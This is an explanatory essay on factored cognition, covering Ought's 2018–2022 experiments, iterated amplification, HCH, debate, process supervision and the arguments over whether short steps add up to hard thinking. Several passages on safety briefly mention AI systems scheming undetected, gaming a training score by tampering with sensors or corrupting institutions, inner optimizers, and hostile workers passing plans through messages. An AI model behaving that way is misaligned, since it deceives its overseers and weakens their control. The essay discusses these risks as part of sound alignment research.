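# Factored cognition: dividing hard thinking into short tasks, for people and for AI

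## What factored cognition proposes

Factored cognition is a proposal for doing hard thinking by combining many small steps, each short enough for a person who does not know the larger problem to complete. The name comes from Ought, a research non-profit in San Francisco that set out the idea in 2018 and then tested it with people. Ought was mostly interested in artificial intelligence. If strangers who each see one part of a problem can solve it together, a machine might learn to handle the parts, and people might be able to follow what it does.

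Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the project's main page, opens with a thought experiment about which questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. The person can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, but can't do much theoretical physics if they have never studied it. Next, the person can delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to copies of themselves. Each copy is just as capable and motivated and has its own 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answer arrives immediately. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. In the next step, each copy gets 100 copies of its own to delegate to, and so on.

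With two levels of delegation, there is one person at the top, 100 copies below and 10,000 below those, for a total of 10,101 workers. If they all use their full 15 minutes, they put in about 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person, but nobody has thought about anything for longer than 15 minutes. A third level brings the total to 1,010,101 workers and about 252,500 hours. It is far from obvious whether all this labour adds up to more than a large collection of 15-minute thoughts. Ought presented this as an open question, asking what such a process could do and which tasks would stay out of reach.

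Ought uses the term for any mechanism that divides sophisticated learning and reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks", done by workers who "don't know the big picture". This definition doesn't specify who the workers are. *Factored Cognition* on the forum LessWrong defines the term more narrowly, as an approach to artificial intelligence. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a chapter in a 2022 programming tutorial, keeps Ought's earlier definition but applies it to programs that call a language model. It uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to split a task.

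Most of the ideas came from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, who was writing about "capability amplification" before Ought's project had produced any results. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* dates from October 2017. Ought, led by the cognitive scientist Andreas Stuhlmüller, took up the part about splitting tasks. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from March 2018, is by its own account mostly a review of Christiano's work, and it is still the best explanation of how the parts fit together.

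### Workspaces, budgets and pointers

Each worker sees a workspace with one question, a body where sub-questions and their answers appear, and room for a reply. Ought's taxonomy uses the example of multiplying 351 × 5019. The first worker asks for 300 × 5019 and gets 1,505,700, then asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She asks someone to add those two numbers and a final 5019, receives 1,761,669, and sends that as her reply. Each sub-question goes to a different worker, who has the same kind of workspace and can split the question again. The questions and sub-questions form a decomposition tree. Each answer goes up one level, to the worker who asked the question, and the person who worked out 50 × 5019 never learns how the result was used.

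With real people, sub-answers take time to arrive. Ought noted that if a worker's clock stops while she waits, she gets extra time to think, which defeats the purpose of the limit. It preferred to stop the clock and have a new person pick up the workspace when the answer arrives. One workspace may therefore pass through several people, and anything a worker had in mind but did not write down is lost. Ought's *Patchwork*, a command-line prototype from 2018, goes further and treats the human as a pure function, so that the same screen always leads to the same action. The worker's only possible actions are to ask a sub-question, rewrite a scratchpad, open a piece of hidden data or reply.

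This isolation between workspaces is the demanding part of the proposal, and it is easy to lose by accident. Someone who plays all the workers in turn remembers the whole problem as they move from one workspace to the next. In a July progress update, Ought (2018) acknowledged that it had so far run only informal tests of this sort, with a single user. It planned to bring in about five participants to find out how much harder the work gets under "true isolation".

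A budget keeps the tree finite. In Ought's taxonomy, the budget is the number of calls to workers allowed. Whoever asks a sub-question states how much of her own budget the answer may use, and the amount actually used is then subtracted from what she has left. Without a limit, the tree becomes what Christiano calls HCH, an idealised, infinite tree of people consulting one another.

If every question had to fit on one worker's screen, the scheme would fail at simple tasks such as sorting a list of a million items, because nobody could give the first worker the list. Ought addresses this with pointers, which are short references to large texts or data structures. A worker sees a label such as "#1" and can open it or pass it on unread. A novel can be stored as a chain of pointers, each of which opens to show a sentence or two and another pointer to the rest. A worker can then ask for a summary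 of a book she could never read in her 15 minutes.

In *Patchwork*, a worker can pass along a pointer to an answer that nobody has produced yet, and has to wait only if she opens it. This saves time, but Ought noted that if the question then goes unanswered, a later worker may be asked to multiply 7 by the words "I can't answer that question".

More generally, a bad decision at the top of the basic scheme ruins the answer, and a mistake lower down passes upward unless a worker along the way catches it. Ought considered several fixes. Workspaces could persist after the first reply, so that later workers could return to them and improve an answer that began as "I don't know". A "reflect" command could turn the whole tree into an object that workers ask questions about, such as how much of the budget went to each kind of operation. But Ought recognized that reasoning about a large tree is probably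 hard for the same reason that the original problem was, because no worker may look at more than a fragment of it.

### An estimate worked through

Ought's taxonomy includes the question of how many US dimes it would take to fill a bathtub. In the full tree below, the volume of a dime is Ought's figure, and the other numbers and the way of splitting the question are illustrative.

| Question the worker sees | Sub-questions the worker asks | Reply |
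|---|---|---|
| How many US dimes would it take to fill a bathtub? | Volume of a dime; volume of a bathtub; gaps between coins; final sum | About 530,000 |
| What is the volume of a US dime, in cubic centimetres? | None | 0.34 |
| How much does an ordinary bathtub hold, in cubic centimetres? | Inside measurements; their product | 300,000 |
| What are the inside length, width and depth of an ordinary bathtub, in centimetres? | None | 150, 60 and 40 |
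| What is 150 × 60 × 40? | None | 360,000 |
| When someone pours small coins loosely into a container, what share of the space is metal? | None | 0.6 |
| What is 300,000 × 0.6 ÷ 0.34? | None | 529,412 |

Seven workers take part. The worker with the bathtub question gets 360,000 for a perfect box and subtracts some for the sloping sides before replying. Suppose the whole question came with a budget of 20 calls. The first worker uses one and allows up to eight for the bathtub question. That question uses three, one for its own worker and one for each of the two workers below, and the other five return to the first worker. The remaining three sub-questions use one call each, so 13 of the 20 are left.

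Only the first worker knows that the job is to fill a tub with dimes. Each of the others has a self-contained subtask, which a person can solve without knowing the larger task. The first worker therefore has to specify the units in every question, because the people below her can't guess which units would help. She also has to think to ask about the gaps between the coins. If she didn't, all the sub-answers would still be correct, but the arithmetic would give about 882,000, which is two-thirds too high, and no one below her could notice the error.

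In Ought's own handling of the dime question, the first worker delegates even the choice of method. She puts the original question behind a pointer, asks what ways there are to approach it, gets back a list of five (also behind a pointer), and asks someone to apply each approach. This version passes the original question down the tree, where a worker may open it. So isolation comes in degrees, which the word "mostly" in the definition allows for.

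### How it differs from teamwork and crowdsourcing

People have always divided up mental work, but factored cognition gives each worker much less context than usual. Members of a team in a law firm or a laboratory know roughly what the project is for, ask each other what a request meant, and remember last week's work. In factored cognition, a worker has little more than the text of the question and any pointers that come with it.

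*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), part of the founding literature, compares coordinating several copies of an AI model with organising a human team, and gives reasons to think the copies would be easier to manage. They need not collaborate efficiently, because ten copies that together do 10% better than one are already useful for training. They can also work one after another, and they have no office politics or conflicting preferences. Christiano and his coauthors think the success of human organisations supports the assumption that groups can outdo individuals. It does, but it is weaker support for the version of factored cognition in which workers are isolated, because people in organisations share much of the context that those workers lack.

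Crowdsourcing is a closer comparison. A platform that pays strangers to label photographs also sends out tiny tasks to people who may not know their purpose, but the client has usually divided up the job in advance and wants the labels. In factored cognition, the workers decide how to divide the question at every level, and recording those decisions is a large part of the purpose. Ought wanted machine learning systems to learn deliberation, which requires data on how people deliberate. The only concrete way it knew to get such data was to have people think in explicit actions within narrow contexts. A model could then imitate those actions, and using the model repeatedly would scale up the process.

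*Patchwork* already contains a very crude form of this imitation. When a workspace is identical to an earlier one, the program repeats the recorded action instead of asking a human. This works well for routine tasks in which the same few actions recur, such as checking whether a list is in order, but poorly when workspaces differ slightly. Ought had not yet added budgets to the program, and expected them to make otherwise identical workspaces look different. As one remedy, it considered showing workers only a budget rounded to the nearest power of ten.

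### Amplification, distillation and the growing tree

Replaying old actions does not reduce the human labor enough. If a machine replaced nine of every ten workers in the thought experiment, two levels of delegation would still need about 1,000 people and three levels about 100,000. A real tree can stall at a much smaller size. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes what it calls an extreme case from its experiments on judging answers, in which 22 participants worked through 195 assignments on 42 sub-questions. After more than two months, they still had no answer to the top-level question.

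Christiano proposes getting around this by replacing whole branches of the tree with a trained model. His method, iterated amplification, alternates between two steps. The first is to build a slightly larger group of workers. The second, distillation, is to train one fast model to reproduce the slow group's answers. Copies of that model then make up the next group.

The thought experiment illustrates the intended gain. It starts with a model that has learned to answer questions as one person would in 15 minutes. A person who can call this model 100 times can do the work of 101 people. A second model is then trained on the resulting answers. If the training goes perfectly, one call to the second model does the work of 101 people, and a person with 100 such calls can do the work of 10,101. Each answer in this second round takes 15 minutes of one person's time and 100 model calls. A third round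 adds another level to the tree for about the same effort per answer, whereas people alone would need a hundred times the labour. The training requires many such answers, on a range of questions broad enough to include all the sub-questions that come up. The equivalence is only as good as the imitation, because each model's mistakes carry over into the next round.

In the version that Christiano and colleagues implemented, a human expert *H* works with a model *X*, forming a system written as Amplify^*H*(*X*). The expert receives a question *Q*, asks a fixed number of sub-questions one at a time, gets *X*'s answer to each, and then writes a final answer *A*. From the record of many such sessions, a helper model, *H′*, learns to predict which sub-questions the expert asks and how the expert combines the replies. *H′* then stands in for the expert and produces large numbers of question-and-answer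 pairs with *X*'s help, and *X* trains on those pairs. All these steps run at the same time rather than in separate rounds. At the start *X* answers at random and its sub-answers are useless, so it can learn only what the expert manages unaided. Once *X* has learned the easy answers, the expert can use them to give slightly better ones, and *X* learns those. In the notation of *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), where Amp(*M*) is the system of human and model, the procedure repeatedly trains *M* to imitate Amp(*M*).

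The method doesn't require a known answer to the big question. This appealed to OpenAI, whose researchers wanted to train AI on tasks too large for a person to perform or even judge. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network. A person can split the task into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and how the two might interact, and can tell whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. OpenAI assumed that people can split tasks and do the smallest pieces, and the method builds everything else from these two abilities.

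AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that gave Christiano's 2017 post its title, learned in a similar loop. A slow search found better moves than the program's neural network would have picked alone, and the network learned to predict the result of the search. In Go, however, the rules determine who won, while in iterated amplification the only standard for a good answer comes from how people choose to split questions and combine the replies.

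Christiano and colleagues say training discards the decomposition, so the finished model does not contain the tree, and *X* may end up solving the task in a way that looks nothing like the expert's steps. They consider this an advantage, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it makes the hope of following a machine's reasoning step by step harder to fulfil. In Ought's description, a model imitates single actions and the system keeps applying them. This would leave the steps in view, but the system would then need the computation to run the tree.

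## Whether it was meant for people or for machines

Ought meant factored cognition mainly for machines. Ought's early demonstrations showed people splitting up questions for other people, but between 2018 and 2022 Ought and its supporters kept describing the method as a way to build, train or check AI systems. People stood in for machines that nobody could build yet, provided examples for machines to learn from, and were expected to use the answers eventually.

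These statements are evidence of what Ought was trying to do, not of whether it would work, but they affect how to read the experiments. If a group of strangers takes longer over a puzzle than one person working alone, that counts against a proposal to make people more productive. It counts less against a proposal for training AI, where the extra labour may eventually cost very little.

### The plan in 2018

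In April and May 2018, Stuhlmüller gave a talk about the project at the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the Future of Humanity Institute, two academic groups that worked on AI safety. He began with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work. Most researchers explicitly trying to build it trained agents in simulated environments and rewarded them for doing well at particular tasks. The agents developed their own ways of making decisions, which nobody supervised directly. Stuhlmüller thought this would make it hard to know whether such a system was aligned, by which he meant that all its thinking was directed at the tasks people wanted help with.

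Stuhlmüller proposed an alternative research programme called internal supervision, in which a model would imitate people's recorded reasoning steps. A bad result would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorse. He said this was far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point. He also expected practical systems to combine internal supervision with training on results.

It isn't obvious what to train in such a programme. In Go, the task is to choose moves, the data are recorded games and the objective is to win. For Stuhlmüller, the task was to answer questions, the data were the recorded actions of people in workspaces, and the objective was to choose the actions that people would endorse after deliberation. This objective is partly circular, because the system is supposed to improve deliberation itself. He thought the circularity might be useful, since the feedback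 could improve along with the system and always stay a step ahead of it.

One of Stuhlmüller's examples would make no sense as a tool for people. A person who knows a language can usually tell just by looking whether one sentence contradicts another. He suggested splitting this task into many tiny ones that make little use of the workers' own grasp of the language, perhaps by deriving a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of its sub-phrases. He conceded that this would take an impossible amount of computation, and that finding the right way to split the task would be much harder than doing it. But he wanted a procedure that could scale to languages none of the workers knew, and he expected distillation to make the full computation unnecessary.

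In 2018, Stuhlmüller said that training such a model in any rich domain would need techniques substantially better than the state of the art. Ought was also struggling to make any non-trivial predictions in a separate project on people's slow, considered judgements. He therefore put everything beyond basic automation out of scope for Ought at that time. Ought instead ran experiments on people, which needed no machine learning, to find out whether people can split up hard thinking at all.

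Ought's funders heard a slightly different emphasis. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2018)* describes a grant of $525,000 in May 2018 to a new organisation whose mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". That sounds like a tool for people, but the grant came from the foundation's programme on risks from advanced AI, and Open Philanthropy said it considered amplification relevant to AI alignment. An undated copy of Ought's website has the same mixture, with machines doing the thinking and people using the result. Ought hoped its research would lead to tools that help millions of people with everyday questions and choices, while the research itself was about training algorithms to answer questions when feedback on the answers is hard or impossible to get.

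### Human experts and machine experts

Ought came closest to treating people and machines alike in June 2019, when Stuhlmüller gave a talk called *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*. His example was a person who wears glasses and wonders whether to have laser eye surgery. She could consult experts, some of which might be machine learning systems. He asked the audience to assume that none of them cares about her and that they only try to maximize the score she gives their answers, in money or in reward signals. He then asked whether she could arrange things so that they would be as helpful as an expert who does care.

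He set aside the complications specific to each kind of expert, such as people knowing different things and wanting more than money, or machines needing suitable architectures and data. He focused on the part of the problem they share, and pointed out that it already exists among people. For example, someone who funds a university to find the best treatment for cancer has to rely on researchers who also want to look impressive and get citations. A mechanism that worked on self-interested human experts might work on machines too, and Ought could test it on people straight away.

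Stuhlmüller thought the problem was more urgent for machines than for human experts, though. If nobody solved it for experts, he expected more or less business as usual. With machines, he worried about the gap between what people can measure and what they want. He thought this gap was perhaps somewhat bad already, as when Facebook maximised the attention people gave its feed, and could become quite large in the long run.

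Christiano was more explicit about his priorities in July 2019, when he published an appeal for staff, money and experiment participants for Ought. He was by then a donor to Ought and a member of its board. He wrote that his best guess about how to align AI could "literally involve training AI systems to replace humans in Ought's current experiments". He wanted those experiments to work well at scale before any AI system was powerful enough to take part. Trials with people would also let him revise or reject the scheme while there was still room for error.

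Christiano saw benefits for people. He noted that it is easier to hire someone to run a conference that gets a high approval rating than one that helps the participants figure out how to get what they want, and that society would gain from knowing how to delegate the second kind of job. But he said the problem would not be his highest priority if it had no relevance to AI. He had some reason to stress AI, since he was asking for help from readers who worried about it, but his ranking agrees with Stuhlmüller's.

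### A reader asks

In July 2020, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans published an account of a 2018 experiment in which programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical puzzles. A reader asked in the comments whether factored cognition was supposed to be useful for humans or was a tool "intended mainly for AIs". The reader vaguely remembered that the idea was to run very powerful AIs only for a short time, so that someone could deactivate them before they became unfriendly.

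Other readers, who were not speaking for Ought, replied with their own interpretations of the project. The first said the plan is to start with something weak but aligned, either a human or a model that imitates one, and make it more powerful. This raises the questions of whether the system stays aligned as it grows and whether it can compete with AI that developers build in other ways. This reader thought the factored cognition hypothesis, the claim that a tree of short human steps can do every task that matters, was only about the second question. If splitting up the work made an AI much less capable, developers would have strong incentives to build something else, which might not be aligned. On this reading, the programmers in the relay were helping to find out how capable a system of short human steps could be, and whether they gained any advantage themselves didn't matter.

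A second reply, evidently from the forum user Vaniver, disputed the starting point, saying that the basic unit only had to be "cheap" and "honest", not aligned. *Vaniver's View on Factored Cognition* (Vaniver, 2019) had explained these terms a year earlier. A unit is honest if it devotes all its computation to answering the question and if all messages between units are in plain English and visible to the operator. It is cheap because ten minutes of a person's time costs a few dollars, and because nobody needs to figure out how intelligence works to collect such samples, as the learning algorithm has to handle that. Vaniver had previously believed that Christiano wanted to chain small aligned things together into a big aligned thing, and warned readers not to take the newer account as Christiano's either.

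The first replier was surprised, and quoted a summary of iterated amplification by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. In Cotra's account, there is reason to hope that a group of copies of the model stays aligned because each copy acts as a human personal assistant would. So the alignment of each copy seems to matter there. But the first replier noticed that Stuhlmüller's 2018 definition of alignment, in which all the system's thinking is directed at the task, is nearly the same as Vaniver's definition of honesty. Vaniver answered that "aligned" had once suggested something stronger, closer to being glad afterwards that you ran the program.

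Much of this disagreement was therefore about what a word meant, but the stronger sense of the word also matters. Other readers doubted that people are aligned even with themselves, since most people who suddenly gained massive power would probably do terrible damage by accident. So someone who gives honest answers for ten minutes may still be a poor choice to copy a million times.

Vaniver also compared the honest system to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job. An outsider could follow the official flow of information and see everything that was happening. But real officials have reasons to favour their own departments and tell the boss what he wants to hear, and training doesn't remove such incentives by default. The designers therefore have to make the system honest, which short steps alone won't do.

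Goldhaber, who had led the experiment, said he had hoped to learn how difficult this kind of problem-solving is, but he didn't think the results allowed much of a conclusion. People did get something out of the method as a by-product. Goldhaber found it useful in his own work. He said that when he leaves a project for a week and comes back, he is in a relay with his past and future selves. He also used some of what he learned from watching the players to design templates for groups that make forecasts together. One of the players reported thinking differently about how to document projects.

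### Why the steps are short

Ten-minute turns are mostly a nuisance for a human team, because each newcomer has to spend part of the turn catching up. They are more attractive to someone who wants to train a machine.

One advantage of short tasks is that examples are easier to collect. The first replier pointed out in 2020 that a researcher can get many ten-minute samples of what a human does, but few ten-year samples. At 2,000 working hours a year, one ten-year sample takes as much labour as 120,000 ten-minute ones. Ought offered participants $25 an hour in 2019, or a little over $4 for ten minutes, which fits Vaniver's estimate of the price.

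Isolation also makes the record more complete. A person who spends a month on a problem develops hunches, and a log of her actions shows what she tried next but not why. A model that learns from the log has to infer the reason. Short turns in isolated workspaces keep workers from building up unrecorded context like this, though each still brings general knowledge that no log captures.

Small steps are also easier to check and to imitate. In 2022, in *All of stuhlmueller's Comments + Replies*, Stuhlmüller explained why he expected small component models to be easier to align than one big model. He thought a smaller model was less likely to be scheming undetected, and that researchers had a better chance of working out what was going on inside it. A narrow, well-specified task would also make it easier to collect plenty of feedback on the kinds of cases the model will meet, and to search for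 cases where it fails.

Ought's staff illustrate the difference in difficulty with the question of whether a medical study was double-blind. The system can divide this into successively narrower questions: whether the participants were blinded, whether there was a placebo, which paragraphs mention placebos, and whether one particular paragraph states that there was one. To answer the last question, a model reads the paragraph and gives a confidence level and the relevant phrases, which a person can check in seconds.

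These advantages depend on what happens to the steps afterwards. A reader of Stuhlmüller's 2018 talk asked: if distillation trains a model only on the top question and the final answer, why does it matter whether the answer came from a tree of tiny steps or from a few experts talking normally? The reader thought the experts would be more efficient, and could see why someone would divide a task too hard for one person, but not why anyone would divide a question that one person could answer.

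A later comment in the same discussion said the solution was in Christiano's 2019 appeal. Christiano starts with a person who wants an answer but can't tell good work from bad. She splits the job of judging the work into smaller questions, which other experts answer under the same rules. Ought calls this use factored evaluation. Here the steps are needed to decide which answers to reward, even if the trained model never reproduces them.

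Another forum user proposed a useful test of the reasons for short steps. In it, a model answers as an average person would after thinking for ten minutes, and the operator can raise the ten minutes to 1,000 days at a proportionally higher cost. The user asked whether there would still be any point in splitting up the work. If the only problem was a shortage of long samples, there would not be, and the operator should increase the thinking time instead. But 1,000 days of continuous thought would bring back all the unobserved state that isolation was meant to remove, so someone who wants to check the reasoning would still have grounds to divide it.

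The advantages are unrelated to switching an AI off before it turns hostile, which is what the reader in 2020 half remembered. The tree keeps running after each worker stops a few minutes in, so if hostile workers could pass a plan along in their messages, the time limit would not stop it.

The misreading has some basis, though. Vaniver had originally seen the constant conversion of thoughts into written messages as a security measure, because a system that thinks for arbitrary lengths of time might develop what researchers call an inner optimizer, a process inside the system that pursues its own aims. The first replier added, on second thought, that the reader's recollection sounded a bit like "myopia", the proposal that an AI should consider only the question in front of it and not the long-term consequences of its answer. Both ideas are about what happens during a step, and neither requires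 anyone to switch the system off in time.

### Supervising the process

By 2022 language models could handle many of the small steps, so Ought could study decomposition without human workers. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which Ought published that April, used new terms for the choice Stuhlmüller had described four years earlier. It placed AI systems on a spectrum from process supervision, where designers build a system from steps that people can understand and supervise those steps directly, to outcome supervision, where they train the whole system at once and supervise only its final results.

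A system with separate parts can still be at the outcome-based end of the spectrum. Ought gave the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its three neural networks looks like a model of the world. But training adjusts all three together to earn the most reward, so this network need not represent the world in any way a person would recognise.

Ought illustrated process supervision with the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help or hurt her. She clarifies the question and searches for papers. She checks whether each study addresses her question, had participants similar to her, was a randomised trial or a meta-analysis of trials, and has an acceptable risk of bias. She discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none remain. She won't find out for a long time, if ever, whether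 her decision was correct, so her confidence has to come from how she reached it.

Ought said the fundamental problem in building such a system was reducing long tasks to short, "independently meaningful" ones, and named factored cognition as the solution. This is a little looser than its 2018 definition. A step can have a clear meaning on its own even if the worker doing it knows all about the larger task, so process supervision does not strictly require workers to be ignorant of that task.

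Ought had two arguments for supervising the process, the first about usefulness. Machine learning does well where results arrive quickly, as when the goal is to keep people watching videos or persuade them in a short conversation. But nobody can collect thousands of results on the 30-year consequences of a policy. If AI can learn only from outcomes, it will improve at persuasion faster than at planning.

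The second argument is about safety. A system trained to score well will eventually have an incentive to game the score, and a very capable one might do so by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. Ought believed that designers might avoid this if they understood every component's role and had good reasons to expect each component to fulfil it.

I find the first argument easier to accept, since it requires no predictions about AI takeover.

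It does assume that people can recognise a good process without seeing the results, and one of Ought's examples may not fully support this. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its plan and modules, but part of that understanding presumably came from seeing the results of tests on the modules.

Ought acknowledged that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end, and that in computer vision and language processing such systems had already replaced more structured ones. It hoped that an advanced process-based system might protect itself by having one part review proposed changes and reject any that blurred the roles of the components. A reader commenting on Ought's Alignment Forum copy asked why the people maintaining a system would build in such a rule when they were under strong pressure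 to improve its results. The reader thought modular systems had a better chance of winning on cost. For example, a company that makes robot arms could combine a general vision network with a general action network and share the expense of training them with many other users. Another reader replied that maintainers would have their own reason to care about process, because a system trained only on results may misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

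Ought was by then building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to help people review scientific papers. In 2022, Ought defined success for the project in two ways: Elicit should greatly increase the amount of good reasoning in the world, for both experts and non-experts, and it should teach people something about how to build safe AGI. An outside overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, likewise lists Ought's approach as supervising process and augmenting alignment researchers.

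Stuhlmüller saw this work as the natural continuation of the experiments with human participants. The users were also part of the research. Ought wanted reasoning steps that people endorse, and its staff thought this would be hard to achieve without users who cared about good reasoning and had real problems to solve. Stuhlmüller did not claim that Elicit's approach was safe just because a person reads the answer and decides what to do. He wrote that for AGI there isn't much of a distinction between giving advice and taking actions.

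In the early experiments, people did the steps so that researchers could learn about future models. By 2022, models were doing the steps and people were using the answers. One project can serve several uses at once, as Elicit did.

| Use of factored cognition | Who does the steps | Who uses the answer |
|---|---|---|
| People as test subjects | Volunteers or paid participants | Researchers, who mainly want to know whether the method works |
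| People helped | Mostly language models, though other people could do it | The person who asked the question |
| Source of training data | People whose actions a program records, later with help from models | Developers, who train a model on the record |
| Structure for running models | Model calls | A person, or another model call higher in the tree |

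## Arguments that small steps can add up to hard thinking, and the objections

According to the factored cognition hypothesis, a tree of short human steps can do every task that matters. Critics and supporters disagree about whether a tree can do tasks that normally take someone months of thought, such as proving a new theorem, when nobody in it has spent months on the problem. Neither side doubts that strangers can work together on simpler tasks, such as adding up a column of figures.

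The usual way to make the claim exact is through HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"), Christiano's recursively defined, infinite tree of people. HCH's answer to a question is whatever a particular person would write after a fixed time, say an hour, if they could ask HCH sub-questions and get immediate replies. Each reply comes from another copy of the person, who also has an hour and can ask sub-questions. In the simplest version, every sub-question goes to a fresh copy who knows only the text of the question. In strong HCH, which Christiano treats as the normal version, a person can return to a copy they consulted earlier and can tell one copy how to reach another. Nobody can build HCH, but iterated amplification would approach it if every round of training were perfect.

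### Two versions of the hypothesis

Rafael Harth wrote a series of LessWrong posts to formalise the idea, in which he separated two hypotheses that people had been treating as one. One is about HCH and the other is about debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

In Harth's idealised debate, the first debater gives an answer, a list of statements that support it, and a further statement that the list implies the answer. The second debater picks any one of these statements. The first debater then explains it in the same way, and they continue until they reach a statement the judge can assess directly. The judge sides with the first debater only if confident that this last statement is true, and being 80% sure isn't enough.

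The debate version of the hypothesis is that every correct answer has a tree in which the judge can verify every leaf. The tree only has to exist, because Harth assumes that the debaters are clever enough to find it. The HCH version is that HCH returns the correct answer to every question, so the people in HCH have to find a good tree themselves.

A small example shows the difference. Three statements establish that 8,633 is not a prime number:

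- 89 × 97 = 8,633.
- 89 and 97 are whole numbers greater than 1.
- The product of two whole numbers greater than 1 is never prime.

Anyone with a calculator can check all three in under a minute, and a debate judge needs to check only the one the opponent picks. But someone who starts with only 8,633 has to find the 89, which takes 24 attempts if she tries the prime numbers in order. HCH could still do this easily by delegating the divisions. For a 600-digit number, a computer could check the multiplication just as fast, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors.

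Harth gives a less artificial example from linear algebra. He splits a proof that a certain kind of operator does not exist into seven claims. One claim is that λ² + λ + 1 equals (λ + ½)² + ¾, which a judge can confirm with school algebra, without knowing what an operator is. But whoever wrote the proof had to think of the approach first. Harth was cautiously optimistic about debate and doubtful about HCH.

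### Any algorithm, if someone can find it

The most general argument for the hypothesis is that workspaces are computationally universal, meaning workers can carry out any algorithm a computer can. In his 2018 talk, Stuhlmüller pointed out that workers could act as an interpreter for a programming language.

A worker receives a pointer to a piece of a program and another to the current values of its variables. If the piece is a number, she replies with that number. If it is the name of a variable, she looks up the value. If it is an instruction to add *A* and *B*, she asks one worker for the value of *A* and another for the value of *B*, and adds the replies. If it calls a function, she gets the values of the inputs, then asks another worker to work through the function's text with those values filled in. A few rules like these cover a whole programming language. No step takes more than a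 few minutes, and no worker needs to know what the whole program does.

The universality argument is correct, but it doesn't show that people working in short tasks can solve hard problems. Stuhlmüller himself said that if the system can't solve a problem, it will be because these people can't come up with the right program, not because the system can't run it. The argument applies equally to clerks who know only the interpreter's rules, and nobody would expect them to discover a cure for a disease.

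Stuhlmüller's answer was to use the system itself to work out how to decompose a problem, as in Ought's version of the dime question, where the first worker delegates the choice of method. The more of her budget she gives to that choice, the more the approach can differ from what she would have chosen herself. Workers can also ask how to look for approaches before they look for any. Stuhlmüller considered this in some ways the most important of his examples, because he didn't think a tree could produce very good solutions if it relied on each worker's own idea of how to split the problem.

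Harth doubts that this is enough, because people usually discover good sub-questions by answering earlier ones. A chess player can ask how to deal with her opponent's bishop only after she has worked through several lines and noticed that the bishop matters in most of them. A worker who had to name the best sub-questions in advance would have to solve most of the problem first.

Harth offers a simple model of how answers to sub-questions add up. A person solves a question when her progress on it reaches the question's difficulty. Harth finds it most plausible that each answer adds a fraction *c* of the progress made so far, since people who understand more ask better questions. Starting from 1, progress after *t* sub-questions is then (1 + *c*)^*t*. If each answer instead added a fixed share of the difficulty, every question would take the same number of sub-questions. That can't be right,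 because one good hint nearly finishes an exercise on dividing complex numbers but does almost nothing for Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

In this model, how long one person can keep working matters a great deal. Suppose a worker in the tree gets through 60 sub-questions in her hour, and each increases her understanding by 10%. She finishes with about 300 times the understanding she started with. A person thinking alone can give each question only a few seconds, so suppose each adds only 0.01%. At five seconds per question, the lone thinker matches the worker's gain after about 57,000 questions, or 80 hours, and can then carry on for years. The worker has to stop after her hour, so if a question needs more than a 300-fold gain, she fails even when all her sub-answers are perfect.

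Nobody has measured *c*, and the model doesn't allow for a worker passing her understanding to a successor. Harth argues separately that she mostly can't. One worker has to write down each insight, and another has to recover it from the text. A worker who answers one sub-question leaves out whatever seemed irrelevant to it, even if it was her most important finding for the whole problem. Once work has begun, nobody can usefully ask what to do next without describing everything the others have already learned. So a good deal depends on how much understanding survives a written hand-over, which people can test.

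### What a very large tree could do

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the series for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with most of Harth's analysis but not with the conclusion. Harth had excluded brute force, in which the tree tries all possible decompositions, and Shah thought this excluded too much. If every worker asks two sub-questions, a tree 99 levels deep has about 2^100 workers, or 10^30. Even with a billion workers, Shah did not expect the reasoning to look anything like one person's thinking, and he thought searches that would be hopeless for a person might become practical. With perfect training, 99 rounds of iterated amplification would approximate the 99-level tree. He guessed that imperfect training might multiply the resources needed by something like 100.

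A large tree of short tasks is practical only if a trained model replaces entire branches. Automating 90% of the individual steps isn't enough, because a task with a billion steps would still leave 100 million for people to do.

Stuhlmüller compared the project to "good old-fashioned AI", the research tradition that tried to write down reasoning as explicit rules. He said Ought was essentially trying to succeed where that tradition had failed. Ought's main advantage was that it could specify exponentially large computations, because it never planned to run them directly. The drawback is that without running the full tree, developers can compare the trained model only with a slightly larger group made from the previous model.

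Harth estimated an 85% chance that Ought would fail to demonstrate something like having people solve the hardest exercise in a textbook they had not read, with at most 30 minutes each. Before writing the series, he would have said 50% to 60%. Shah also didn't expect a small number of people to manage this without additional tricks, but he thought iterated amplification might work anyway. A failed experiment would therefore do little to settle their disagreement. Shah's position is harder to test because the tree he has in mind is far larger than any group of people.

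### Knowledge that takes longer than a short task

Stuhlmüller chose the textbook problem because it seemed especially hard for factored cognition. A student who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics book has solved many easier ones and built up concepts and hunches along the way. A large group of people with 15 minutes each would need a written substitute for that experience. He suggested that workers might translate the book's definitions and propositions into large structures of pointers, so that later workers could ask whether one proposition implies another, but he said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to replace the student's learning. The pointers would at best capture what the book states, while a student also develops a sense of which method suits which exercise.

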